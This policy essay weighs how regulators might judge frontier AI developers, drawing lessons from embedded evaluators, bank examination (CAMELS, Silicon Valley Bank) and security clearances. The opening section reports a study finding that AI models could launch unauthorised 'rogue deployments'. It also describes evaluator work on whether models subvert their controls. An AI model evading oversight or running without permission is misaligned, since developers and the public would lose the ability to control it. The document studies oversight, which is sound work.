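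Some evaluators have already examined developers from the inside. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a 2026 study in which METR worked closely with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. METR concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. A regulator that had trusted any of the four for its good intentions would have missed this, because the weaknesses could exist even in a company whose staff were entirely sincere.

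### Promises in September, agreements in November

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Amodei called for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Altman made a similar pledge on September 12. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to such calls by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but to none from Meta.

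More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and several heads of evaluation organisations. They asked for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, including private conversations with staff. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and protection from retaliation. Companies could black out sensitive material only temporarily and for a few reasons, such as security and privacy.

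OpenAI soon set out its own terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they included time for a company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security hole, which criminals could exploit, but would be harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety tests don't work.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would detect it. Goodfire will study how models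 work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thinks this looks much like contract work.

The fourth assessor, Transluce, published unusually detailed terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

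| What the open letter asks for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Access like that of senior employees | Selected models, records and tests; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Candid private conversations with staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| Limited, temporary redactions | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion |
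| Public release of findings | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models; Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee after trying its contact and executives |

Apollo and Transluce kept some important rights. Apollo says that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Both can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will publish a list of every access request that OpenAI refused.

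None of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

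By December Apollo was also complaining. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo thought OpenAI had restricted its access too tightly for the assessment to be credible. Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, said that in OpenAI's view the work covered "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

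OpenAI's terms clearly fall short of employee-like access, but that doesn't establish whether Altman made the pledge in bad faith. OpenAI had no legal duty to sign anything, it chose assessors with good reputations, and a cautious company might well begin with a small trial. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't finalised. If OpenAI grants much wider access then, the pilots will look like a first step, but if it sets the same limits again, Korbak's reading will be more convincing. Evaluators with access this narrow may have only a small chance of exposing a problem, so a developer with something to hide could host them at little risk.

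Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. NPR mentions a recent outside report, which alarmed people in the field, on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. A company that allows an unwelcome report is more credible than one that only makes promises, but officials would still need to compare the terms of Anthropic's pledge with the open letter's conditions line by line, as they would with OpenAI's.

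### Two sets of recommendations

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends that developers start embedded assessments now. These should cover at least how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns. A six-week pilot can't provide continuous assessment, because it would catch a badly run test in December but not one in March, and a company that knows the dates can behave well for six weeks.

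*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal, covers more of the company. It calls for independent auditors to use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their practices with relevant standards. The auditors would assess the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions. Each conclusion would lapse when the facts it relied on changed.

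Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to rely on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would require more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so regulators will have to place some trust in even a well-audited developer for now.

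A regulator that relies on observation must also judge whether the evaluators can be trusted. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and free use of their models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, like the body that oversees American accounting firms. Several contributors to their paper work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain work from the plan, but these safeguards would constrain their employers too.

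A regulator would also have to receive the results. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public gets a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to regulators in some cases. Laws that require auditors could make this routine. Without the full report, an official who wants to know whether OpenAI's tests work will have to rely on the committee to act on anything the public version leaves out.

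## How bank supervisors judge management

Bank examiners can read a bank's records themselves, so supervisors don't have to rely on its board to report bad news. At the largest American banks, examiners work on the premises all year. Examiners also grade a bank's managers, and American supervisors have used a uniform system for this since 1979. Hundreds of the graded banks later failed, so economists can check how useful the grades were.

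### Why governments examine banks

A bank lends out money that its depositors can withdraw at any time. If many loans go bad, or enough depositors lose confidence at once, the bank can fail within days, and the panic may spread to other banks. Most depositors have little reason to watch for this, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers each of them for up to $250,000 per bank. Managers can therefore take risks knowing that the insurance fund will bear part of any loss. Prudential supervision is the government's effort to keep banks from failing. It includes checkable rules, such as the Basel capital requirements, but supervisors also examine how managers run each bank.

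Bank supervisors judge management because a bank's accounts show trouble late. A loan officer who stops checking borrowers' incomes will probably increase this year's profits, and the defaults may take three years to appear. An examiner who reads a sample of the loan files can notice the problem at once.

American law generally requires a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks with good ratings. Congress recently made more banks eligible for the longer cycle, and Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that as many as 188 community banks may qualify. At the biggest banks, examination is continuous. Resident examiners read the reports that go to the board, meet the staff who manage risk, and choose subjects for closer review.

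Bank supervisors' findings are confidential at first. If an examiner discovers that a bank has no realistic plan for raising cash in an emergency, she can write this up as a "matter requiring attention", a criticism that goes to the board and requires the bank to act. If the bank does too little, the supervisor may ask the directors to sign a private agreement. A public cease-and-desist order may follow if the practice is "unsafe or unsound". That finding can also support daily fines or even the end of the bank's deposit insurance, according to *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a joint rule from the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

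This looks much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, except that the public can't see the lower steps. Secrecy prevents a bad rating from starting a run on the bank, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the examiner was fair or whether anyone followed up. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a suggested compromise of publishing each bank's overall rating after 90 or 180 days.

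### The CAMELS rating

American examiners grade six aspects of a bank from 1 (best) to 5. The initials spell CAMELS.

| Component | What the examiner wants to know |
|---|---|
| Capital | Could the bank absorb unexpected losses? |
| Asset quality | Will borrowers repay, and has the bank set aside enough for those who won't? |
| Management | Do the directors and executives understand and control the bank's risks? |
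| Earnings | Are profits large and steady enough to support the bank? |
| Liquidity | Could the bank pay depositors who wanted their money back? |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much would it lose if interest rates or other prices moved? |

The examiner also gives the bank a composite grade, which is not a simple average. A bank with a 1 or 2 is basically sound, one with a 3 needs more supervision than usual, and one with a 5 will probably fail without outside help.

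Under criteria in use since 1996, examiners grade a bank's management on how well the board oversees the bank, how managers plan for new risks, and whether internal reports and audits are reliable. They also check whether one person dominates the board, whether executives enrich themselves at the bank's expense, and whether there are capable successors. They consider how managers have responded to earlier criticism from auditors and supervisors.

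Examiners grade management mostly on competence, incentives and past behaviour, and little on good faith. An honest but disorganised chief executive can earn a 4, while a cynical one who fears the supervisor and keeps tight controls can earn a 2. Examiners come closest to judging sincerity when they consider self-dealing and responses to criticism, and in both cases they can cite conduct, such as a cheap loan to a director's brother or a warning that the bank ignored for a year.

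The 1996 criteria give the management grade "special consideration" in the composite grade. A council of American bank regulators reported in a Federal Register notice (2026) that management had influenced composite grades more than any other component between 2000 and 2025, particularly in recent years.

Suppose a bank earns a 2 on everything except management, where it gets a 3. It is solvent and profitable, but it no longer legally counts as "well managed", so it may need permission for some kinds of expansion that its competitors can start freely. If it is small, it may also pay more for deposit insurance, because the FDIC gives management a quarter of the weight among the component grades it uses to set small banks' premiums. If the management grade worsens to a 4 or 5, the supervisor may decide that the bank needs new managers.

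### Fitness tests for owners and executives

Supervisors also judge some individuals before they gain power over a bank. In the United States, anyone who wants to buy control of a bank must notify its regulator, which can object based on the buyer's competence, experience or integrity. A troubled bank must notify its regulator before it appoints a director or senior executive. People convicted of crimes involving dishonesty often need the FDIC's consent to work at a bank.

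Banning a banker who is already in the job is harder. The regulator has to prove misconduct, such as a breach of the law, and a harmful result, such as a loss to the bank. It must also prove either personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Under American law, regulators therefore do judge bad faith here, but only in one person's past acts, and the banker can demand a hearing.

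Britain went further after the 2008 crisis, when its regulators penalised very few senior bankers. Banks had spread decisions across committees, which made it hard to prove who was responsible for what. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, regulators must approve anyone taking a top job. They consider the person's honesty and integrity, competence, and finances. Each manager also has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

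Two cases show the difference between judging competence and judging honesty. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system that failed, locking many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023 because he had not done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. They did not accuse him of dishonesty. Also in 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, from senior roles in finance. It found that he had recklessly approved a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

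An AI law could borrow the statements of responsibility without requiring officials to approve executives in advance. If every developer had to name the executive who answers for its biological-weapons tests, an attorney general who obtained the manager's memo would at least know whom to question. If a board replaced an honest chief executive, prior approval would let officials assess her successor, but it would also give them a veto over who leads a politically important company.

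### How well the ratings predict failure

Economists test whether examiners learn anything that outsiders can't by comparing forecasts of bank failure made with and without the supervisors' ratings. A 2025 study by Correia and colleagues, cited in the council's Federal Register notice, found the ratings more informative about failure than balance-sheet measures alone. This is good evidence for inspecting banks from the inside but weaker evidence for judging managers, because a composite rating also reflects what examiners learn from loan files.

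The information also goes out of date. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found in 1998 that once a bank's rating was more than about two quarters old, a statistical model based on the bank's public accounts usually predicted failure better than the rating did. A frontier developer may release several models in that time.

Another difficulty is that a rating can change what happens to the bank. The council cites research by Kupiec and colleagues, who found that banks' lending grew much more slowly after a downgrade. If a bad grade leads a bank to take fewer risks and it survives as a result, the grade may look like a false alarm.

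Examiners also disagree with each other. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal and three other economists used this rotation to compare how the two groups graded the same banks, and found that federal supervisors downgraded them almost twice as often. Differences between the banks can't explain a gap that size, so a bank's grade depended partly on which supervisor examined it. The economists could detect this only because they had thousands of examinations to compare. With five AI developers, it would be difficult to tell whether a low grade was due to a strict examiner or a bad developer.

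### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled to more than $211 billion in the two years to the end of 2021. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

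The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own performance that April. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but Federal Reserve examiners had known about many of the problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. Supervisors rated its management satisfactory until the summer of 2022. That August they judged its governance deficient and began to draft a private agreement that would have required improvements, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later.

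The review attributed the delay partly to a change in the Federal Reserve's approach after 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. On this account, the examiners' judgment was mostly sound, but their superiors were too slow to act on it.

Critics of the examiners think instead that the long list of findings distracted both the examiners and the bank from the one danger that mattered. The OCC and FDIC cite the failure as a reason to focus on material financial risks. The critics have a point, because people could see this danger without judging the managers' character. By September 2022, the bank's public accounts showed unrealised losses on its bonds about as large as its shareholders' entire stake. The capital rules let a bank of its size ignore those losses. A stricter, checkable rule might have forced it to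 act a year earlier.

Both accounts pose a problem for proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies. Examiners had access, legal powers and several years of warnings, but the bank failed before they used most of those powers. Deadlines might have helped, such as a rule that any finding left open for six months automatically leads to a public order.

### Reputation risk and debanking

American examiners could once criticise a bank for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would hurt it. Since almost any unpopular customer can bring bad publicity, officials could use the idea against businesses they disliked.

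Conservatives and cryptocurrency companies said that officials had pressured banks to close or refuse accounts for political reasons, which they called "debanking". In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for payday lenders and other businesses it suspected of fraud. The FDIC had earlier put gun sellers on a list of higher-risk merchants. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC asked several banks to pause their cryptocurrency business. It is hard to know how many customers lost accounts because of official pressure, since banks also drop customers who are unprofitable or expensive to check for money laundering, and they can't always explain why.

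In 2018 the head of New York's Department of Financial Services urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association. The association sued, and in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let it pursue its claim that she had coerced companies in order to punish its speech. New York has now put its AI oversight office in the same department.

The federal banking agencies told their examiners in 2025 to stop considering reputation risk, and President Trump ordered regulators that August to remove it from their guidance. In April 2026, the agencies announced a binding rule against using reputation risk (OCC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). Officials may not rely on a danger to a bank's public image unless it is clearly and directly related to the bank's financial or operational condition (Compliance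 Alliance, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). They also may not use their powers to punish lawful political activity or protected speech, according to RegAlert's summary (2026).

According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026), the two agencies argued that considering reputation risk had made examinations subjective without helping to predict failures. They also thought examiners could deal with real threats under more concrete headings, such as credit and liquidity. This seems right for most cases. If a scandal is likely to drive depositors away, an examiner can still criticise the bank for not having enough cash to pay them.

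Legislators writing AI laws could copy the ban on punishing lawful speech almost word for word. The ban removes a bad reason for treating a company harshly but still lets officials judge whether the company is competent.

### Narrower grounds for criticism

The 2026 rule on "unsafe or unsound" practices goes much further. Courts had often relied on a description from 1966, under which a practice could be unsafe if its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new definition, a practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely to harm them or to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. An examiner can still issue a matter requiring attention on weaker evidence, if material harm "could reasonably be expected" under foreseeable conditions or if the bank has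 broken a banking law.

Supporters of the final rule think examiners had been making banks spend too much time on paperwork. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision Unsafe and Unsound Final Rule* predicts less overreach and more consistency if attitudes inside the agencies also change. One supporter complained to the agencies that examiners had come to use private criticism to impose requirements on individual banks without going through the public rulemaking process.

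Opponents replied that once harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. They feared that supervisors could no longer address unlikely but enormous dangers, and they considered poor policies and procedures an early sign of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC answered that this last claim did not match their experience. They also argued that examiners could have criticised Silicon Valley Bank under the new standard, because a rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. That may be true, but a rise is easier to call foreseeable after it has happened. The Federal Reserve's own review had also attributed part of the delay in acting to demands for more evidence.

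Examiners still have to use judgment under the agencies' new definition. The agencies declined to define "likely" as a percentage or "material" as an amount of money, or to list the standards of prudent operation. Examiners will decide these questions using "objective facts and sound reasoning". The agencies also dropped their plan to apply the definition to individuals. Under that plan, a careless loan officer at a huge bank could have escaped any penalty, since he might never endanger the bank as a whole, and then moved to a small bank and done the same thing there.

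Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, objected that two-thirds of the largest banks were rated not well managed even though most were financially sound, according to National Mortgage News' *Bowman's reform agenda targets ratings, supervision, capital*. In November 2025, the Fed changed its grading so that a large bank can have one deficient grade, if it is the milder kind, and still count as well managed. By June 2026, roughly 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, according to Campbell (2026), *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*.

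Some banks may have improved, but the new definition probably explains much of such a large jump within two years. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the change, called it "tantamount to grade inflation" in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025). Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had only one grade of this kind in August 2022, for governance, so it would probably have kept its well-managed status under the new system.

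The council's May 2026 proposal would make similar changes to CAMELS. It would end the special consideration for management. Examiners could generally give management a 3 or worse only when weak risk management created material financial risk, though unreliable reports or serious breaches of the law could also justify that grade. The council also asked whether a poor management grade should be rare when a bank's other grades are satisfactory. If examiners followed that principle closely, the management grade would rarely warn of problems before they showed up in the other grades.

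Bankers wanted the council to do more. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that the industry suggested possibly abolishing management grades. Their strongest argument is that examiners may count one weakness twice, first in the component it affects and again under management. Others thought the plan was dangerous. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argued that less scrutiny of managers would cause regulators to miss future problems. Barr had earlier said the management grade "ties the others together", according to Reg Report's *Fed’s Barr warns of ‘real dangers’ from weakened bank supervision* (2025). Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks and supervisors both complained that "material financial risk" was undefined.

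Bowman responded to such worries in a speech, saying that concentrating on financial risk "does not mean neglecting nonfinancial risk", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*. But the May proposal would also stop examiners from considering how managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. That looks like a mistake, because a bank's failure to act on repeated warnings is unusually good evidence about its managers, and an examiner can prove that failure from dated letters without guessing at anyone's motives.

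| Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No criticism based on reputation risk | OCC and FDIC rule in effect since June 9; the Federal Reserve proposed its own in February |
| Narrower "unsafe or unsound practice" and matters requiring attention | OCC and FDIC rule in effect since November 2; the Federal Reserve uses comparable standards in its guidance |
| Easier "well managed" status for the largest banks | Federal Reserve rule from November 2025, already in use |
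| Revised CAMELS grades | Final recommendation announced on December 4; each agency must still adopt it |

Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) gives the November date, and Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve's position. The final version of CAMELS keeps the six components and focuses on material risks, according to the council's announcement (FFIEC, 2026). The OCC expects to publish its own proposal soon, and its examiners will use the existing ratings until it adopts a change, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

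### Are AI developers enough like banks?

When Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, he pointed to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He thought evaluators without such backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also expected them to be either poorly paid compared with the people they checked or eager to become their colleagues.

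Karpf is right about the main difference, which is that a bank would be breaking the law if it refused its examiner, while OpenAI can refuse an assessor's request for documents and the assessor can do little except publish the refusal. But the Enron comparison supports a slightly different conclusion. American law did require Enron to have an independent auditor, but Enron chose Arthur Andersen and paid its fees. A law that required embedded evaluators but let developers choose and pay them would have the same weakness, as the Illinois audit requirement does.

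Even a government examiner would have less evidence to work with at an AI company than at a bank. Every bank reports its losses in dollars each quarter under common accounting rules, which is why regulators can even consider ignoring a bank's weak procedures until they threaten its finances. An AI developer has no comparable measure of the danger its model poses. Its revenue may be rising while its model becomes better at helping somebody make a weapon, and the first clear loss could be a catastrophe. The opponents' worry about improbable but enormous harms is therefore much stronger for AI than for banking. An AI supervisor would have to rely more on evidence about procedures, such as badly run tests and unanswered warnings, and would have few past disasters to show which procedural failures matter.

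The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks but, by Khan's count, roughly five frontier labs, so the government could afford a resident team at every lab. Khan suggests that with so few labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. But examiners would have few other companies to compare each developer with, so a five-point scale would give a false impression of precision.

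Deposit insurance gives bank supervisors a justification and a threat that AI regulators lack. A bank accepts intrusive examination partly in return for a public guarantee, and few banks could survive losing it. AI developers get no guarantee like this. The public still bears much of the risk of an AI catastrophe and collects no premium for it, which is a good reason to supervise developers. But legislators would have to create the powers directly, including a right of access and a penalty that developers would take as seriously as banks take losing their insurance.

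They would also have to find examiners. Bank examiners train for years, partly at schools the council runs, and learn methods that change slowly. AI examiners would need skills for which developers pay very high salaries, and would have to relearn part of the job with each generation of models. A shortage could weaken OpenAI's federal proposal, which would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate models before release. Khan points out that the centre could not block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would probably miss the deadline most often for the models hardest to test.

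## How security clearances judge people and companies

Bank examiners grade managers mainly on competence, but the officials who decide which Americans may see government secrets also have to judge honesty. In 2019, more than four million people were eligible for a security clearance. The officials work from published criteria, so their record is a good test of whether written guidance can keep judgments of character fair and accurate.

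### From questionnaire to appeal

An applicant for a security clearance needs an agency or contractor to sponsor her for a job that requires one. She then answers a long questionnaire about past jobs, debts, drug use, arrests and foreign relatives. Investigators compare her answers with police, court and credit records. For a top-secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her.

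An official called an adjudicator decides the case under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. There are thirteen guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
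- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline explains why the subject matters, lists facts that raise a concern, and then lists mitigating conditions that can remove it.

Adjudicators assess the "whole person" rather than adding up a score. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, describes this as weighing many variables in someone's life, favourable and unfavourable. Adjudicators consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, why she did it and whether she is likely to do it again. If they are still unsure, SEAD 4 requires that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". A criminal court, by contrast, acquits a defendant when it has a reasonable doubt.

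An agency that refuses or revokes a clearance normally has to give its reasons and allow a reply and an appeal. Contractors' employees get more protection under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). They can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, question witnesses, and appeal to a board. The government has to prove any facts the applicant disputes, but the applicant has to persuade the judge that she should have the clearance despite those facts.

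### An undisclosed debt

Suppose an engineer applies for a clearance while owing $30,000 on credit cards. Two of the accounts went to debt collectors after her divorce. The questionnaire asks about debts like these, and she answers that she has none. An investigator finds them on her credit report. By the time an adjudicator reads the file, she has repaid everything.

The debt comes under the guideline on finances. Someone who is badly in debt may be tempted to sell secrets, and a history of unpaid bills may suggest poor self-control. But under the guideline, it counts in a person's favor if the debt had a cause largely beyond her control, such as divorce, and she acted responsibly. A good-faith effort to repay also counts in her favor. If the engineer began paying before she applied, the debt alone would probably not stop her. Judges tend to give her less credit if she began only after the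 investigator asked about the debt, because by then she needed the clearance.

Her false answer is more serious. It falls under the personal conduct guideline, which concerns deliberate omissions, so the adjudicator has to work out what she knew. She may have answered honestly if the collectors wrote only to the house her former husband kept, but she lied if she had argued with them on the phone a week earlier. The adjudicator can forgive even a lie if she made "prompt, good-faith efforts" to correct it before anyone confronted her.

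The guidelines therefore turn a vague question about her character into narrower ones about letters, phone calls and dates. The adjudicator still has to judge whether she was honest, but mostly in one answer on one form. AI regulators could write similar conditions for a developer that reports an incident late. They might treat the delay as less serious if the company reported the incident before an outsider found it, relied on legal advice it had obtained at the time, and has since fixed the cause.

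It is less clear how much the guidelines constrain adjudicators. National Security Law Firm's *Most People Encounter SEAD-4 Too Late—and Misunderstand It Immediately* argues that they don't determine the decision and only tell adjudicators "how to justify the decision they choose." The firm sells help to applicants, so it benefits if the process looks hard to predict. But the text of SEAD 4 gives the firm's view some support, because it assigns no weights to the thirteen guidelines and allows an adjudicator to refuse someone because of a single concern.

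### Clearing a company

A company that wants to work with classified information needs a facility clearance, which is a closer parallel to AI regulation than an individual's clearance. Federal rules require the company to have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. Officials must therefore judge the company's character, but they spend much of their effort examining who controls it and how it protects information.

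Officials assessing a company start with its key management personnel. The most senior executive and the officers responsible for security and insider threats need personal clearances. Other directors and executives don't need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified information. The company must report changes in its ownership or key managers, so officials learn when someone they relied on has left.

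Officials also look for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company has to disclose, among other things, its foreign debts, its foreign directors and any foreign investor with at least 5 percent of its voting shares. If a foreign owner could influence secret work, the company may still get a clearance by limiting that owner's power. For a small investor with no right to a board seat, a board resolution that denies it access to secrets may be enough. An owner that controls the company may have to accept a special security agreement, under which government-approved American directors outnumber its own representatives on the board. The American subsidiary of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems operates under such an agreement. A proxy agreement is stricter and requires the owner to give most of its voting power to American citizens with clearances.

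These arrangements make the foreign owner's intentions matter less, so officials don't have to decide whether it means well. An AI regulator could limit commercial pressure in the same way, for instance by requiring a safety committee that can delay a release and that investors can't dismiss. Foreign ownership is also directly relevant to AI, since state-backed funds from the Gulf have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

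| Part of a facility clearance | Possible equivalent for an AI developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record of integrity | Whether earlier reports to regulators were accurate | Past reports and internal test logs |
| Cleared key managers | Vetting of executives who answer for dangerous-capability tests and security | Their past conduct and conflicts of interest |
| Limits on foreign control | Limits on anyone who could force a release or obtain the model | Shareholder agreements, loans and cloud contracts |
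| Protection of secrets | Protection of the files that make up a trained model | Access logs and inspections |
| Duty to report changes | Notice when a key executive leaves or a safety committee loses powers | Board records |

Officials could examine most of this without judging whether the developer is sincere. But facility clearances exist to stop secrets leaking. A developer could guard its models perfectly and still release one that helps people build weapons, so an AI regulator would also have to judge the company's safety testing.

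### What is known about accuracy

The intelligence agencies that published figures in the 2010s mostly refused clearances to less than a tenth of applicants, and revoked them even more rarely. The low rates may mean adjudicators are lenient, or that people who expect to fail don't apply. Nobody can calculate how often adjudicators are wrong, because rejected applicants never get the chance to betray anything and successful spies aren't discovered.

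Researchers have also published little on whether two adjudicators would reach the same decision about the same file. Economists have been able to compare federal and state bank examiners because both graded the same banks, but a clearance file usually goes through only one agency. The files have often been incomplete. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 87 percent of the investigation reports for new top-secret clearances granted by the Defense Department in one month lacked some required documentation.

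The clearance system has failed to stop some of the most damaging spies in American history. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He passed two polygraph tests during those years and paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Robert Hanssen spied on and off for more than two decades while working for the FBI. Many American spies seem to have decided to spy only after they had their clearances, so even an adjudicator who judged them perfectly as applicants could not have caught them.

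Because betrayal is so rare, false alarms are an even bigger problem here than in the earlier example of 100 developers. The National Research Council calculated in 2003 that if ten of 10,000 employees were spies, a polygraph tuned to catch eight of them would also implicate about 1,600 innocent employees. Every AI developer has a commercial reason to cut corners, so bad faith may be more common among developers than spying is among officials. If so, a smaller share of the alarms would be false.

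The government has moved toward continuous vetting, partly because people change. It used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances about every ten. Computers now check criminal, financial and other records continuously, so the government can learn of an arrest within days. The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists February 2020 guidance on how agencies should prepare for the new system, and the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by late 2021.

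Record checks still miss conduct that leaves no record outside the workplace. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that superiors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need, and that some deliberately didn't report everything they knew. As at Silicon Valley Bank, people close to the problem noticed it, but nobody acted in time.

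Clearance holders must also report on themselves, including their close relationships with foreign nationals. *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Dupré, 2026) cites CNN's account that Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, received a high-level nuclear clearance in 2019 and held it during a relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy. Huang told Congress he did not believe she was a spy. After a closed hearing, Representative Brian Mast said Huang had claimed to know almost nothing about his clearance, including the reporting requirements. Huang's clearance ended when he resigned in November, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026). Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, but officials had not restored his clearance by December 4.

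### Oppenheimer and Egan

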